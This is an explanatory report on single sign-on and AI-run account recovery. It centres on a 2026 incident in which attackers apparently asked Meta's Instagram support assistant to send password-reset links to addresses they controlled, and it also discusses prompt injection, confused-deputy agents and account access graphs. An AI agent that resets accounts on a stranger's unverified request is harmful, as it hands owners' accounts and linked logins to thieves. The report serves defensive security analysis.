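# AI Account Recovery and Single Sign-On: How One Wrongly Recovered Account Opens Others

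## How shared sign-in and account recovery work

Account recovery is how an online service restores access for someone who can no longer sign in normally, for example after forgetting a password or losing a phone. Web forms and support staff have long done this work. Some companies now want to give it to an AI agent, a program built on a language model that talks to the locked-out person and can trigger steps such as a password reset. In March 2026, Meta announced such an assistant for Facebook and Instagram to help people "resolve account problems", according to *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026). By June, a failure to verify email addresses during password resets had exposed more than 20,000 Instagram accounts, according to *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (Muncaster, 2026).

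A mistake in account recovery can also expose a person's accounts on other sites if those sites accept the recovered account for sign-in. Many websites have a button that lets visitors sign in with an account from another company, such as Google or Facebook. The company that checks who the person is acts as the identity provider, and the website that relies on that check is the relying site. Using one account to enter many relying sites is called single sign-on, or federated sign-in. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines federation by the fact that the relying site does not verify the person's password or device itself.

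Besides the sign-in buttons on public websites, employers and universities use single sign-on to give people one login for unrelated internal systems, and large companies use it to connect their own products. For *O Single Sign-Off, Where Art Thou?*, Ghasemisharif, Ramesh and colleagues (2018) crawled the million most popular sites and found that 6.30% supported single sign-on. They collected the data between September 2017 and January 2018, so the figure describes an earlier web, but it gives an idea of how many sites can depend on a few dozen providers. Anyone who puts an AI agent in charge of account recovery at an identity provider is also making that decision for the sites that rely on the provider.

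### One login, step by step

Shared sign-in typically uses two standards, OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. OAuth 2.0 lets a person give one service limited access to their account at another, so that a photo-printing site can read pictures stored with a social network, for example. It has no standard way to pass on who the person is, so OpenID Connect builds on it to add one. *OpenID Connect Core 1.0 incorporating errata set 2* (Sakimura, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) defines three versions of the login, the most common of which uses a temporary code.

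Before anyone can use it, the printing site registers with the social network, which records the web addresses to which it may send people back. A login then goes like this:

1. The person clicks the sign-in button, and the printing site sends their browser to the identity provider. The request names the site, the return address and the information the site wants.
2. The provider compares the return address with those on record. They must match exactly.
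3. The provider checks the person, for instance by asking for a password. If the browser already holds a cookie (a small piece of data that a site stores in the browser) from an earlier sign-in at the provider, the provider may ask nothing at all.
4. The provider asks the person to agree to share the information, unless they agreed on an earlier visit.
5. The provider sends the browser back to the printing site with a code.
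6. The printing site's server contacts the provider's server directly, presents the code and receives an ID token and an access token.
7. The printing site checks the ID token, reads from it which person has signed in, and lets them enter.

Exchanging a code for the tokens keeps them out of the browser, where malware might read them. It also lets the provider confirm that the server asking for the tokens belongs to the site it registered.

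All of this depends on the provider's check of the person. The specification by Sakimura and colleagues leaves the methods for that check, such as passwords or cookies, out of scope. A relying site can therefore follow every rule and still admit an impostor whom the provider has already accepted. This can happen through account recovery, when someone talks the provider into resetting a password and then passes its check as easily as the owner used to.

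### Tokens and subject identifiers

A token is a piece of data that a service accepts as proof of identity or permission. The two tokens in the login have different purposes.

The ID token is a signed statement about the login. It identifies the provider that issued it, the relying site it is for, and the person, and it gives the times of issue and expiry. It can also include when the person last proved their identity and the methods they used. The specification defines no field to show that the account was recently recovered, although providers may add their own.

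The access token lets the relying site fetch data or take actions at the provider on the person's behalf, such as reading a profile or, in the printing example, retrieving the pictures. It is evidence of permission, but not reliable evidence of who is using the site. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) forbid relying sites from treating an access token alone as a sign that the person is present, because the token may stay valid long after they have left.

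The ID token identifies the person by a subject identifier, a permanent code such as 24400320 that the provider never gives to anyone else. Different providers may use the same code for different people, so a relying site has to store the provider's name with the code. Sakimura and colleagues allow no other field to serve as a person's unique identifier. Email addresses are unsuitable because people change them and a provider may give an old address to a new customer. Some providers give each relying site a different code for the same person, which makes it harder for two sites to match their records.

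Single sign-on is usable because the code is permanent. A person can change their password, phone and email address and still find their account at the printing site. A recovery doesn't change the code either, even if it gives the account to the wrong person. Whoever controls the account afterwards is identified to every relying site by the same code as before.

### Sessions and linked accounts

Once the printing site has accepted the ID token, it opens its own session, usually by setting a cookie in the browser. It then treats that browser as signed in and does not need to ask the provider again. The session can continue after the ID token expires, which may be within minutes. NIST's *General-Purpose IdPs*, a chapter on identity providers (IdPs) in the same guidelines, describes this as the usual case and adds that when a provider ends its session with a person, the sessions at relying sites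 do not necessarily end. An attacker's session at a relying site can therefore continue after the owner regains the provider account.

The provider's session may also stay open after the printing site's session ends, and the provider can then issue a fresh ID token without checking the person again. In an example from NIST, a person signs in at the provider and visits a relying site 30 minutes later. The provider can confirm their identity based on the earlier check, but it must report how recent that check was. If 30 minutes is too long for the relying site, it can ask the provider to check the person again.

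When someone arrives through a shared sign-in, the relying site commonly creates a new account if it has no record of their subject identifier. If the person already has an account there, perhaps with its own password, the site may link the new login to it. This account linking can leave one account with several logins, such as Google, Facebook and a password. Under NIST's *Common Federation Requirements*, a relying site must have the person signed in before it links anything, and should ask them to use a login that the account already has. Otherwise, someone with no access to the account could use linking to get in. Even with careful linking, control of any one login is usually enough to get in, so the account is only as secure as the weakest of the linked providers.

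### Recovery as a second way in

People can prove their identity to a service with something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone or a hardware key; or something they are, such as a fingerprint. Two-factor authentication requires two different kinds of proof, so if a service asks for a password and a phone, a thief who gets one still lacks the other.

Recovery is for people who have lost too many of these proofs to sign in. Under NIST's narrow definition, someone who has forgotten a password but can still prove their identity by other registered means is replacing one proof, not recovering an account. Companies tend to use "recovery" for both cases, as does this report, but the distinction is useful because in the narrow case the service has little left with which to verify the person's identity.

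The most common recovery method is a link or code that the service sends to the email address on file. It proves control of the mailbox, so the service relies on the email company's security and recovery process. A code sent by text message proves control of a phone number, and relies on the phone company not to move the number to somebody else's phone. Both methods assume that the address or number on file belongs to the account's owner, so NIST requires a service to confirm a new recovery address, by sending a code there and getting it back, before using it for recovery. This check shows that the person can read messages sent to the address, but not that they have any right to the account, which the service must establish separately before it accepts the new address.

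Backup codes are long random codes that the service issues in advance and the person keeps on paper or somewhere else offline. NIST asks for at least 64 random bits, or about 18 billion billion possibilities, which makes guessing impractical. A code sent by email or text can be as short as six digits, which allows only a million possibilities, so its safety depends on a limit on wrong guesses and a short life of ten minutes by text or 24 hours by email. The weakness of backup codes is that people lose them. IDPro, an association of digital identity professionals, gives Reddit as an example of a site where a user who has lost the password, the second factor and the backup codes loses the account for good.

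Support staff exist largely for people in that position. They can weigh evidence that no form anticipated, such as old invoices or the date the account was opened, but impostors hope to exploit that discretion. NIST recognises four general classes of recovery: saved codes, codes sent to an address, codes sent to a trusted contact, and a repeat of the original identity check. A provider may also offer recovery through contact with one of its agents, but must justify this with a documented risk analysis. NIST does not discuss AI systems at that point, but an AI agent that judges for itself who should get an account back fits the same description, and there is no obvious reason to hold it to a lower standard than a human agent.

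Account recovery replaces the normal proof of identity, so it has to be about as strong, because an attacker can choose the easier way in. If an account requires a password and a phone for ordinary sign-in but only an emailed link for recovery, an attacker with access to the mailbox needs only that link. Recovery is also more useful to an attacker than a single stolen login because it normally lets them set a new password and register a new device, which can lock the owner out.

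NIST applies this reasoning to accounts with two-factor protection. To recover one, a person must present two recovery codes obtained in different ways, present one code together with a proof they still have, or repeat the identity check if the account began with one. The service must also notify the owner of every recovery. Requiring equal strength will shut out some rightful owners, because a locked-out person has by definition lost some of the normal proof. The Reddit example shows how this happens. A waiting period can partly solve the problem. People seldom need recovery, so a service can make it slower and less convenient than signing in, and the owner may see the notice and object during the wait. A company that uses an AI agent to make recovery quick gives up some of that protection unless it keeps the delay for the riskier cases.

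### What an AI agent changes

A recovery agent consists of a language model and a set of tools. The model reads the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, and any account records that the operator's software adds. It then writes either a reply to the person or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a particular function with particular values. One tool might look up an account, another might send a reset link to the address on file, and a third might replace that address. Ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result to what the model reads next.

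The model can act on an account only through its tools, and each tool's permissions determine how much harm a bad decision can do. If the agent acts on a stranger's request, sending a reset link to the existing address gives the owner a puzzling email, but replacing that address may give the stranger the account.

Account recovery is an awkward job for an AI agent because the locked-out person has not signed in. An agent that sorts mail or books travel generally works for someone who has, so its operator can limit it to that person's data. A recovery agent has to use the service's own authority, which may extend to every account, and unless other software intervenes, the conversation determines which account it acts on.

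That makes the text of the conversation a target. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator did not intend. It is possible because the operator's instructions and the stranger's messages both reach the model as language, and the model has to work out from context which to follow. The injected text may come from the person in the chat, a document they upload, or a profile field the agent reads. Developers train models to give the operator's instructions priority, which makes injection harder but does not guarantee protection the way a fixed rule in ordinary software can.

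An agent can also go wrong without any injection. The model may accept an impostor's plausible story, or a tool may act without a check that its designers thought another component was making. Impostors fool human staff too, and an agent may well be more consistent than a tired employee. But its faults are also consistent, because every caller meets the same model with the same tools. A trick that works on one account will probably work on many, at any hour and in many conversations at once, until somebody notices. The operator can then close the gap for everyone with a single fix.

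Suppose an agent at an identity provider gives an account to the wrong person, who then sets a password, registers a phone and signs in as the owner would. The provider issues ID tokens that are correct in every field, including the owner's subject identifier, and each relying site that accepts one opens its own session. The provider's records show one recovered account and a satisfied customer, so anyone deciding whether to approve the agent, or evaluating one already in use, also has to consider what a single wrong recovery would lead to at other sites.

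## The Instagram recovery failure of 2026

In spring 2026 an AI-assisted recovery tool for Instagram, which Meta owns along with Facebook and Threads, sent password reset links to people who had no right to them. The fullest description is Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter one of its lawyers sent to Nebraska's attorney general five days after Meta discovered the problem. Meta has an interest in how the failure looks, and reporters and researchers dispute parts of its explanation.

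### From announcement to shutdown

Meta had reasons to automate account recovery. The *Class Action Complaint* (2024) in Isgur v. Meta, a proposed class action from September 2024, accused the company of cutting its support staff so deeply in 2022 and 2023 that people with hacked accounts could not get help. It cited a letter in which state attorneys general reported that complaints about account takeovers had risen by 270% to 740% in a year. These are a plaintiff's allegations, but Meta conceded in December 2025 that its support "hasn't always met expectations".

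That concession came in Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (4 December 2025). The company opened a support hub in both apps and began testing an AI assistant on Facebook that could, among other things, help people recover accounts. It also said it had become better at recognising a person's usual devices and locations, and it added an optional selfie video for proving identity. Meta reported that its relative success rate in recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30% in the US and Canada that year. It did not report how often the process let in the wrong person, and a more lenient process could raise both rates.

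The wider rollout followed on 19 March 2026. In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta (2026) described an assistant that could carry out requests, such as resetting a password, as well as answer them, and that typically responded in under five seconds. Meta offered these actions on Facebook and promised them for Instagram "in the future". But Meta also said it had begun offering the assistant to people who could not log in to either app, starting with "select cases" in the US and Canada.

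Meta told the state of Maine that the breach began on 17 April, according to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). The abuse may have started earlier, because 404 Media, which broke the story, found Telegram discussions of the flaw going back to March (Quartz, 2026). Those discussions don't show that anyone had used the flaw by then, but Meta did not explain how it arrived at the April date.

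By Sunday 31 May, instructions for the attack were spreading across several Telegram channels, according to Krebs on Security (2026), a news site about computer crime. That weekend intruders posted pro-Iranian images on the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and the most senior enlisted member of the US Space Force. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* also listed the retailer Sephora as a victim, and MacRumors (2026) named the researcher Jane Manchun Wong and the developer Albert Renshaw, who owned the username "albert". Collectors pay high prices for short usernames, so thieves had a motive to steal these accounts regardless of their contents. Meta confirmed that the Obama White House account was hacked but disputed that the hackers used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

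Meta says it discovered the problem on 31 May, 44 days after the start date it gave Maine. It did not tell Nebraska what alerted it, but the timing suggests that the public uproar did. Critics found this embarrassing, because in March Meta had described an AI system that stopped a takeover by detecting a login from a new place, a changed password and an edited profile. 404 Media recalled that claim in a passage reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit that tracks corporate conduct. The comparison is not quite fair, since Meta had presented the system as an early test of something it would deploy over several years, and the system may not have been monitoring Instagram resets in April.

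On the day of the discovery, Meta disabled the tool and cancelled all outstanding reset links created through the faulty route. It then put all potentially affected accounts behind a security checkpoint that required users to authenticate again, and told the owners to choose new passwords. On Monday 1 June, Meta's communications chief, Andy Stone, said the company had resolved the issue.

More people reported losing their accounts on Tuesday, and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* relayed an unconfirmed claim that Meta had merely removed a button from the app. That conflicts with the company's statement to Nebraska that it had taken the vulnerable code out of service. Meta was sending out reset notices that week, which probably explains some of the late reports, since some owners may have discovered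 older thefts. Still, Meta's statements are the only evidence of when the method stopped working.

The shutdown did not solve the problem for people who had already lost an account. Some victims could not get their accounts back through the AI, and MacRumors reported that they had no way to reach a human. An operator that may have to shut off its recovery agent suddenly needs another way for rightful owners to recover their accounts, especially once the agent is off.

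Meta wrote to Nebraska on 5 June and, according to Claim Depot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026), reported the breach to Maine and Vermont the same day. Meta's Maine filing lists 19 June as the date for notifying users and shows that the company offered them no identity theft protection.

### What the figure of 20,225 counts

The total comes from the form that Meta filed with Maine, which also lists 30 affected Maine residents. In the Nebraska letter, which reports 37 affected people there, Meta says it counted people only if someone had reset their password through the support tool, they had not turned on two-factor authentication, and an unauthorised party had "likely" entered their account.

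Meta calls the Nebraska number an upper bound because some of those accounts "may have been accessed legitimately by account owners". SecurityWeek, a trade publication, noted that the true national total could also be smaller than the number in the national filing. The tool was meant for people who were locked out, and some of them had presumably lost access to the email address on file and given a new one for honest reasons, which could make them look much like thieves in Meta's records.

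this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* reported "at least" 20,225 victims, which turns Meta's ceiling into a floor. The figure does leave people out, however. It excludes everyone whose password an attacker reset but whose account stayed closed because of two-factor authentication. Meta has published no count of all the resets that went to the wrong person, and for anyone judging a recovery agent that would be the more useful number, because it measures how often the agent's side of the system failed and not how often another control made up for it.

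It is also unclear whether the total includes people outside the US. Claim Depot described all 20,225 victims as Americans, but the total on the Maine form is for all people affected, including state residents. The state figures suggest that some victims were abroad. Maine has about 0.4% of the US population and Nebraska about 0.6%, so if all the victims were American, there would be roughly 80 in Maine and 120 in Nebraska. Meta reported 30 and 37. Scaling up from those two figures gives between 6,000 and 7,500 victims in the US, with the rest abroad.

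That estimate is rough. The thieves chose valuable usernames and famous owners, which may be rarer in Maine and Nebraska than in California or New York. Meta had also said in March that help for locked-out people would begin in the US and Canada, which would suggest a mostly North American total unless the company had expanded the service by then. The figure of 20,225 is most likely a worldwide maximum, but Meta has not confirmed this. It averages about 460 accounts a day over the 44 days.

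### The disputed cause

Meta blames a bug in ordinary software. A locked-out person could ask the tool, High Touch Support, to send a reset link to their email address. The system should have first checked that the address matched the one on the account, and refused if it didn't. Meta says the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", but "a separate code path" failed to make this check. By Meta's explanation, the model passed along the kind of request it was built to handle, and the software behind it failed to block it.

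If that is right, the repair is small. Meta has to restore the comparison, look for the same omission elsewhere and switch the agent back on. It promised roughly this, saying it would fix the check before relaunching the tool and was reviewing similar recovery processes across its platforms. It did not promise to change the model or what the model is allowed to do.

Many reporters and some researchers blame the chatbot, saying it gave the attackers access when they asked for it. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that chatbots are as eager to help as human support staff and as easy to trick. The Next Web went further and argued that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity first. If the model's judgement was at fault, restoring the email comparison would close one route but leave an easily tricked chatbot handling the others.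 The operator would need to train the model to be more suspicious, test it against skilled impostors and pass doubtful cases to staff.

The published descriptions contain little sign of trickery, though. The attackers made a short, plain request that an honest person who had lost access to their email might also have made. The comparison with human staff also assumes that staff always follow their procedure.

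In *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, a short comment on the 404 Media story, the developer Simon Willison (2026), who named prompt injection in 2022, thought that this case hardly qualified as one. Nobody had to override Meta's instructions, because Meta had given a chatbot the power to "fast-forward through the entire account recovery process". Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because someone without authority gets it to use its own legitimate authority for them. The remedy is to remove that power, so that no single conversation can hand over an account, however convincing the person sounds and however high the model's confidence is.

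These explanations are partly compatible, but the evidence does not support them equally. Meta's account of the immediate cause is the most specific. Meta gave it to state law enforcement officials, who could hold a false statement against the company, and a working comparison would have stopped the resets it describes. It does not explain why one missing comparison was enough, but Willison's diagnosis does. When safety depends on a single check, a single bug is enough for a takeover. The weakest explanation of this incident is that the chatbot was gullible, although Goldin's warning applies to any agent with real discretion over who gets an account.

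The public record doesn't establish whether the assistant could change the address on an account or only request a reset. Meta describes a reset link that went to an unfamiliar address. Krebs on Security and 404 Media, working from the attackers' own videos, describe an assistant that added a new address to the account. These could be two descriptions of one event, but they imply different permissions. If the assistant could only request a reset, the bug was where Meta says it was. If it could replace the address on file, saying that it worked as intended would amount to admitting that the design was flawed. Techdirt's *Meta Admits Its ‘AI’ Helped Hackers Compromise 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (2026) treats the filing as such an admission. Meta acknowledged that attackers had used the tool but denied that it had malfunctioned.

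Whichever account is correct, the practical lesson for someone judging a similar agent is that the decision about where to send a reset needs a check that no conversation can influence, which was missing here.

### Whether two-factor authentication held

According to several early reports, the attackers also defeated two-factor authentication. Tangermann wrote that changing the email address let them complete the two-factor check. Android Authority reported that they had bypassed two-factor authentication and warned that even people who used it had no real protection.

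The better evidence suggests that the attackers did not get into accounts with two-factor authentication. Meta wrote that a new password let an intruder in only if the owner had not enabled it. The attackers, who had no reason to flatter Meta, also said that their method failed against accounts with a second factor, according to Krebs on Security. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) carries a correction dated 10 June, which states that attackers triggered password resets on accounts with two-factor authentication but did not get into them.

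The confusion probably arose because the recovery process used its own one-time code, which resembles a second factor. The assistant sent this code to an address the attacker had supplied, and the attacker read it back. Instagram's actual second factor is a code from the owner's phone or authenticator app, which the attacker still lacked after changing the password.

An owner with two-factor authentication could therefore find several reset messages and a password that no longer worked, and reasonably conclude that someone had broken in. Wong's first public posts fit this description. But Android Authority also reported Wong's claim that someone had hacked a second account despite two-factor authentication, after Meta had announced its fix. Neither Meta's letter nor the later corrections explain that report. It is a single case, and the thief may have used another method, so it does not outweigh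 the other evidence. But if attackers did get past two-factor authentication, Meta's total of 20,225 would omit those victims, because Meta counted only accounts without it.

The second factor still worked because separate software enforced it at login, regardless of what had happened in the recovery chat. Krebs on Security judged that even a code sent by text message, the weakest second factor Instagram offers, would probably have been enough. The second factor would not protect an account if a recovery agent could also turn it off, as human support staff at many companies can for a customer who has lost a phone.

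### Whether the takeovers spread

Meta listed contact details, dates of birth, direct messages and "connected accounts and linked services" among the information an intruder could have reached. The company said it did not know what information, if any, the intruders had viewed.

Others have read that last item as evidence of a wider breach. this week in security wrote that the hackers could take over "any linked accounts" along with the Instagram account. ClassActionU's *Meta Instagram AI Support Tool Data Breach*, a page that recruits clients for lawsuits, expanded the phrase to "connected third-party accounts". Meta's wording is narrower. It appears under categories of personal data, next to profile photos and birthdays, and may mean only that an intruder could see which accounts the owner had connected. That information helps a thief choose the next target but does not give access to the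 linked accounts.

Meta's letter and the reports by Krebs on Security, The Next Web and SecurityWeek document no resulting takeover beyond Instagram, whether of a Facebook account, a Threads profile or a login at an unrelated site. This is weak evidence that the takeovers did not spread, because Meta's letter is about Instagram accounts and a victim who later lost an account at an online shop might never connect the two events. However, thieves who wanted usernames to sell or a famous page to deface needed only the Instagram account.

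A takeover could spread most directly to Meta's other apps. In Accounts Center, Meta's shared settings page, people can connect their Facebook and Instagram accounts and choose to let one log in to the other. Threads, Meta's text-based network, launched in 2023 with Instagram accounts as its login. Someone who steals an Instagram account may therefore also control the owner's Threads profile, but whether they can get into the Facebook account depends on how the owner set up the connection. The Facebook link matters most for outside websites, because many of them accept a Facebook account for sign-in.

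Meta has not reported whether any intruder used these connections. Its fixes covered Instagram accounts and reset links. Its letter to Nebraska mentions no step to end logins an intruder might have opened elsewhere or to warn other services that had accepted an affected account.

### After the letters

No lawsuit over the incident seems to have reached a court so far, and no regulator seems to have announced an inquiry, though ClassActionU was looking for clients in June. The 2024 class action concerns an older complaint, that Meta left hacked users without help. That complaint is about recovery being too hard for account owners, whereas the 2026 complaint is that it was too easy for thieves.

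Meta does not appear to have announced a relaunch of the Instagram tool. In late November 2026 the assistant's product page still advertised password resets and help for locked-out people in the US and Canada, with actions "coming soon to Instagram". The wording closely matches Meta's promises in March, so the page may be out of date and is poor evidence that the tool has returned.

Meta has continued to expand AI support since the incident. In August, Meta (2026) extended an AI assistant to outside developers who build on its platforms, for questions about permissions and business verification, and expected to reach all of them by mid-September. That assistant explains requirements and does not recover accounts, so a wrong answer wastes some of a developer's time. Meta has not published the results of its promised review of other recovery processes, which would show whether the missing email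 check was an isolated error or part of a pattern.

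## Working out what one account opens

Meta told state officials how many Instagram accounts intruders had probably entered, but it published nothing about which other accounts those had opened. Anyone deciding whether an AI agent may handle recovery can work out much of this in advance by mapping what the account leads to. Security researchers call such a map an account access graph. The researchers who devised the method in 2019 later used it to interview people about their own accounts (Hammann, Crabb and colleagues, *I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected*, 2022).

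### Nodes, edges and recovery

The nodes of the graph are accounts, devices and the things that unlock them, such as passwords and fingerprints. An edge is an arrow showing that one node helps a person get into another. When edges into a node share a colour, a person needs all of the nodes those edges start from, such as a password and a code from a phone. Edges of different colours are alternatives. A dashed edge marks a recovery method.

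Hammann and colleagues give an example with a phone, an email account and text messages. To unlock the phone, a person needs the phone itself and either a fingerprint or a PIN. The unlocked phone has an open email session, so whoever holds it can read the mail but may not be able to change the account's password. The owner gets full control of the email account by entering that password or, if they have forgotten it, by recovering the account with a text message. The phone shows incoming texts in full on its lock screen.

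Each of these settings is common and looks harmless alone, but together they let a thief with the locked phone get into the email account without the PIN or the password. On the graph, the path runs from the locked phone to the text messages and then along the dashed edge to the email account. Someone who reviewed only the email account's password, or only the phone's lock, would not notice this path.

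### Backdoors

Hammann and colleagues call this a backdoor. An account has a backdoor for a particular attacker if that attacker can enter it with the help of a recovery method but not through normal logins alone. The email account in the example has a backdoor for a phone thief, and for someone who persuades the phone company to move the owner's number to a new SIM card. It has none for someone who has stolen the password, because that person can sign in normally. The account is just as exposed in that case, but stricter recovery would not help.

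The researchers checked for four kinds of attacker: those who can read the owner's text messages, those who have the passwords, those who can work out weak secrets such as the answers to security questions, and those who steal devices. The first kind may have fooled a phone company's staff, but none of the four contacts the support desk of the account's own provider. The operator of a recovery agent should add a fifth attacker, who contacts that desk and gets the agent to act for the wrong person. In spring 2026, Instagram accounts without two-factor authentication had a backdoor for this attacker, while accounts with two-factor authentication apparently did not.

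A backdoor in one account carries over to every account further along the path. For example, a site may let people in only through a shared sign-in, with no password or recovery process of its own. If an attacker can get into the provider account only by recovery, the attacker's route into the site also depends on recovery, so the site has a backdoor too. The site's developers did not create this backdoor, and they can close it only by asking for proof that the provider account does not supply.

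### One provider and three sites

This example adds an identity provider and three relying sites to the published one. The person signs in to the provider with a password and a code from an authenticator app. If they lose either, the provider emails them a recovery link and requires no other proof. A photo-printing site accepts only the shared sign-in. An online shop accepts the shared sign-in or its own password. A tax service requires both the shared sign-in and a hardware key that the person registered directly with the service.

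| What the wrong person gets | Accounts this opens | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's password | Shop | 1 |
| The provider account | Provider account, printing site, shop | 3 |
| The email account | Email account, provider account, printing site, shop | 4 |
| The locked phone | Email account, provider account, printing site, shop | 4 |

A wrong recovery at the provider opens three accounts, although the provider made a decision about only one. The tax service stays closed because it requires a hardware key. If the tax service dropped that requirement to make signing in easier, the next wrong recovery would open four accounts, although the provider had changed nothing.

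A plain count ignores the tax service, even though the intruder now has half of what is needed to open it. Hammann and colleagues use a centrality score that gives partial credit. For each node, they list every minimal set of nodes that can open it. A node earns one point for each set that it forms alone, half a point for each set of two it belongs to, a third for each set of three, and so on. The provider account in the example scores 3.5, with a point each for itself, the printing site and the shop, and half a point for the tax service. The email account scores 5.5, because it also opens its own email session and the provider account. For this person, the email account matters more than the provider account that three sites trust, so a provider whose agent sends recovery links by email relies on an email company that may be less careful than it is.

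*Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (2024) uses the same graphs to grade how hard an account is to get into. A login that requires several proofs gets the score of the strongest one, while an account with several alternative ways in gets the score of the weakest. The researchers could not examine every mailbox that people used for recovery, so they assumed the worst and scored each one "low". Under these rules, the provider account in the example also scores low, however good its authenticator app, and so does the printing site that depends on it.

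Suppose the provider puts an AI agent in charge of recovery. If the agent's only tool sends a link to the address on file, the graph does not change, because recovery still requires access to the owner's mailbox. If the agent can replace that address, or restore access to someone who persuades it in conversation, the provider account gains a new recovery edge that starts from a conversation anyone can begin. Instagram's missing check had this effect because it left open a recovery route that required nothing belonging to the owner.

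The graph also changes after a wrong recovery. *Tactics for Account Access Graphs* (Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to cover what happens as owners or attackers add and remove logins. An intruder who sets a new password and registers a new phone no longer needs the recovery route, and the owner's old password no longer works. An operator should therefore draw the graph twice, as it stands and as it would look an hour after a mistake.

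### An early cascade through two support desks

In August 2012 Mat Honan, a writer at *Wired*, lost several accounts in this way to intruders who worked mainly through human support staff. The attack began with a call to Amazon's customer support, according to The Register's *Amazon exploited by hacker in scribe's epic Apple iCloud pwn* (2012). Minutes after the call ended, the intruders had taken over Honan's Apple iCloud account and remotely erased an iPhone, an iPad and a MacBook. They also took over his Google Mail and Twitter accounts. Honan wrote that they had wanted his three-letter Twitter name, much as the Instagram thieves of 2026 wanted short usernames.

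The first link in the chain was the last four digits of Honan's credit card number, rather than an account. Amazon's support desk exposed the digits, and Apple's accepted them, together with an address, as evidence of the caller's identity. Amazon's staff presumably saw this as a minor disclosure, and they had no reason to know that another company treated the digits as proof of identity. Nobody could have found this connection by examining either company's procedures alone.

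The intruders could get into Honan's Google account next because his Apple address was its recovery address. Scientific American's *How the iCloud Hack Happened and How to Avoid Being Next* advised readers not to "daisy chain" email accounts like this and recommended two-factor authentication for Gmail. Honan accepted some of the blame for not having turned it on. It might well have stopped the intruders at Google, where they would have needed another proof of identity.

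By the time of an interview carried by Alabama Public Radio (2012), Honan had recovered the Google account using the company's online tools, but not the data from the erased MacBook, which included a year and a half of pictures of Honan's daughter. The number of accounts on a path is therefore only a rough guide to the harm, because some nodes hold data that nobody can restore. A recovery agent's operator should know which of its own accounts can erase a device or delete an archive.

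### How many sites accept one account

Honan's graph had only a few nodes. Ghasemisharif and colleagues measured how many sites an intruder could in principle reach through a large identity provider. Their crawler looked for login pages that offered any of 65 identity providers. It successfully processed 912,206 of the million sites and found shared sign-in on 57,555 (6.30%). Facebook was the most common provider, on 42,232 sites, ahead of Google on 25,142 and Twitter on 12,294. Shared sign-in was more common among popular sites, at 10.8% of the top 100,000.

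Within that top 100,000, a Facebook account could directly open accounts at 7,287 sites. The researchers then visited every provider's website and found that 52% of providers also accepted logins from other providers. For example, a person could sign in to Bitbucket, which hosts software code, with another provider's account, and then use Bitbucket to sign in to its competitor GitLab. Through such intermediate providers, a Facebook account could also open accounts at 226 sites that did not accept Facebook logins themselves, an increase of 3.1%.

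The increase is small because most sites that accept any provider already accepted Facebook. It might be large for a smaller provider. If few sites accept that provider's accounts directly but one of them is itself a large identity provider, most of the reach will be indirect.

Both numbers are upper limits, because nobody has accounts at 7,287 sites and the researchers had no data on how often people chain one provider to another. The true figure for one person depends on which shared-login buttons that person has clicked. An intruder may also reach accounts the owner never linked, because some sites will attach a shared login to an existing account without the owner asking, and can use the provider account to open new accounts in the owner's name.

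For the same study, researchers created their own accounts at 29 websites and 66 phone apps that accepted Facebook logins, then signed in as an intruder would to see what they could reach. In most cases they could do whatever the owner could. A ride-hailing account let them follow trips as they happened, and a travel account contained a passport number. A dating profile or a travel booking may matter more to the owner than the social network account that opens it.

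These findings describe the web in 2017. Jannett, Westers and colleagues reported in *SoK* (2024) that a July 2023 crawl of a million sites found shared sign-in on 45,532 of them, or about 5%. The share was 30% among the top 1,000 sites and 3% in the lower half of the list. Google had overtaken Facebook as the most common sign-in provider, and Apple was third.

The drop from 6.3% to 5% is not good evidence that shared sign-in has declined, because the newer crawl searched for ten providers instead of 65 and used a different list of sites. Jannett and colleagues also found that searching pages for phrases such as "Sign in with Google", as most earlier crawlers did, misses 19% of the buttons, so the older figure was probably too low.

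Jannett and colleagues counted 88,994 sign-in buttons on their 45,532 sites, an average of almost two per site. A user of a site with several buttons may have linked any or all of those providers, so a provider cannot tell from the login page whether its own account opens that user's account there.

The most recent large count comes from a study of passkeys, which are login keys that a phone or computer stores and that work only on the genuine site. *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (Bhardwaj and Sastry, 2026) examined the top 100,000 sites on a March 2025 list and found 9,397 that supported passkeys. Of these, 75.2%, or about 7,100 sites, offered Google sign-in. The study counted a site as supporting passkeys if people could use one through Google, so the percentage can't be applied to all sites. The number of sites is more useful, and it is close to the 7,287 that accepted Facebook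 sign-in in 2017.

Mobile phone companies now act as identity providers too, alongside social networks and email companies. *One Click to Leak* (2026) examines websites that accept sign-in through phone companies. For people who sign in this way, the phone company's support desk is their identity provider's recovery process.

### What people know about their own links

Hammann and colleagues tested whether people know what their accounts open and protect them accordingly. They interviewed 20 people for 60 to 90 minutes each in February and March 2020. The interviewer first asked about devices, passwords, email accounts and shared sign-ins, and entered the answers into a program that drew the graph and searched it for backdoors. The participant then looked at the result and discussed it.

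The graphs had between 30 and 59 nodes, and the real numbers were probably higher because the interviewer did not ask for every account. In 14 of the 20, the most central node was a device, most often the phone. All but two people used text messages as a second factor or recovery method for at least one account, and almost half let their phones display those messages while locked. Seven graphs had loops. In three of them, the loop was two email accounts that could each recover the other, so an intruder who got into either could get into the other.

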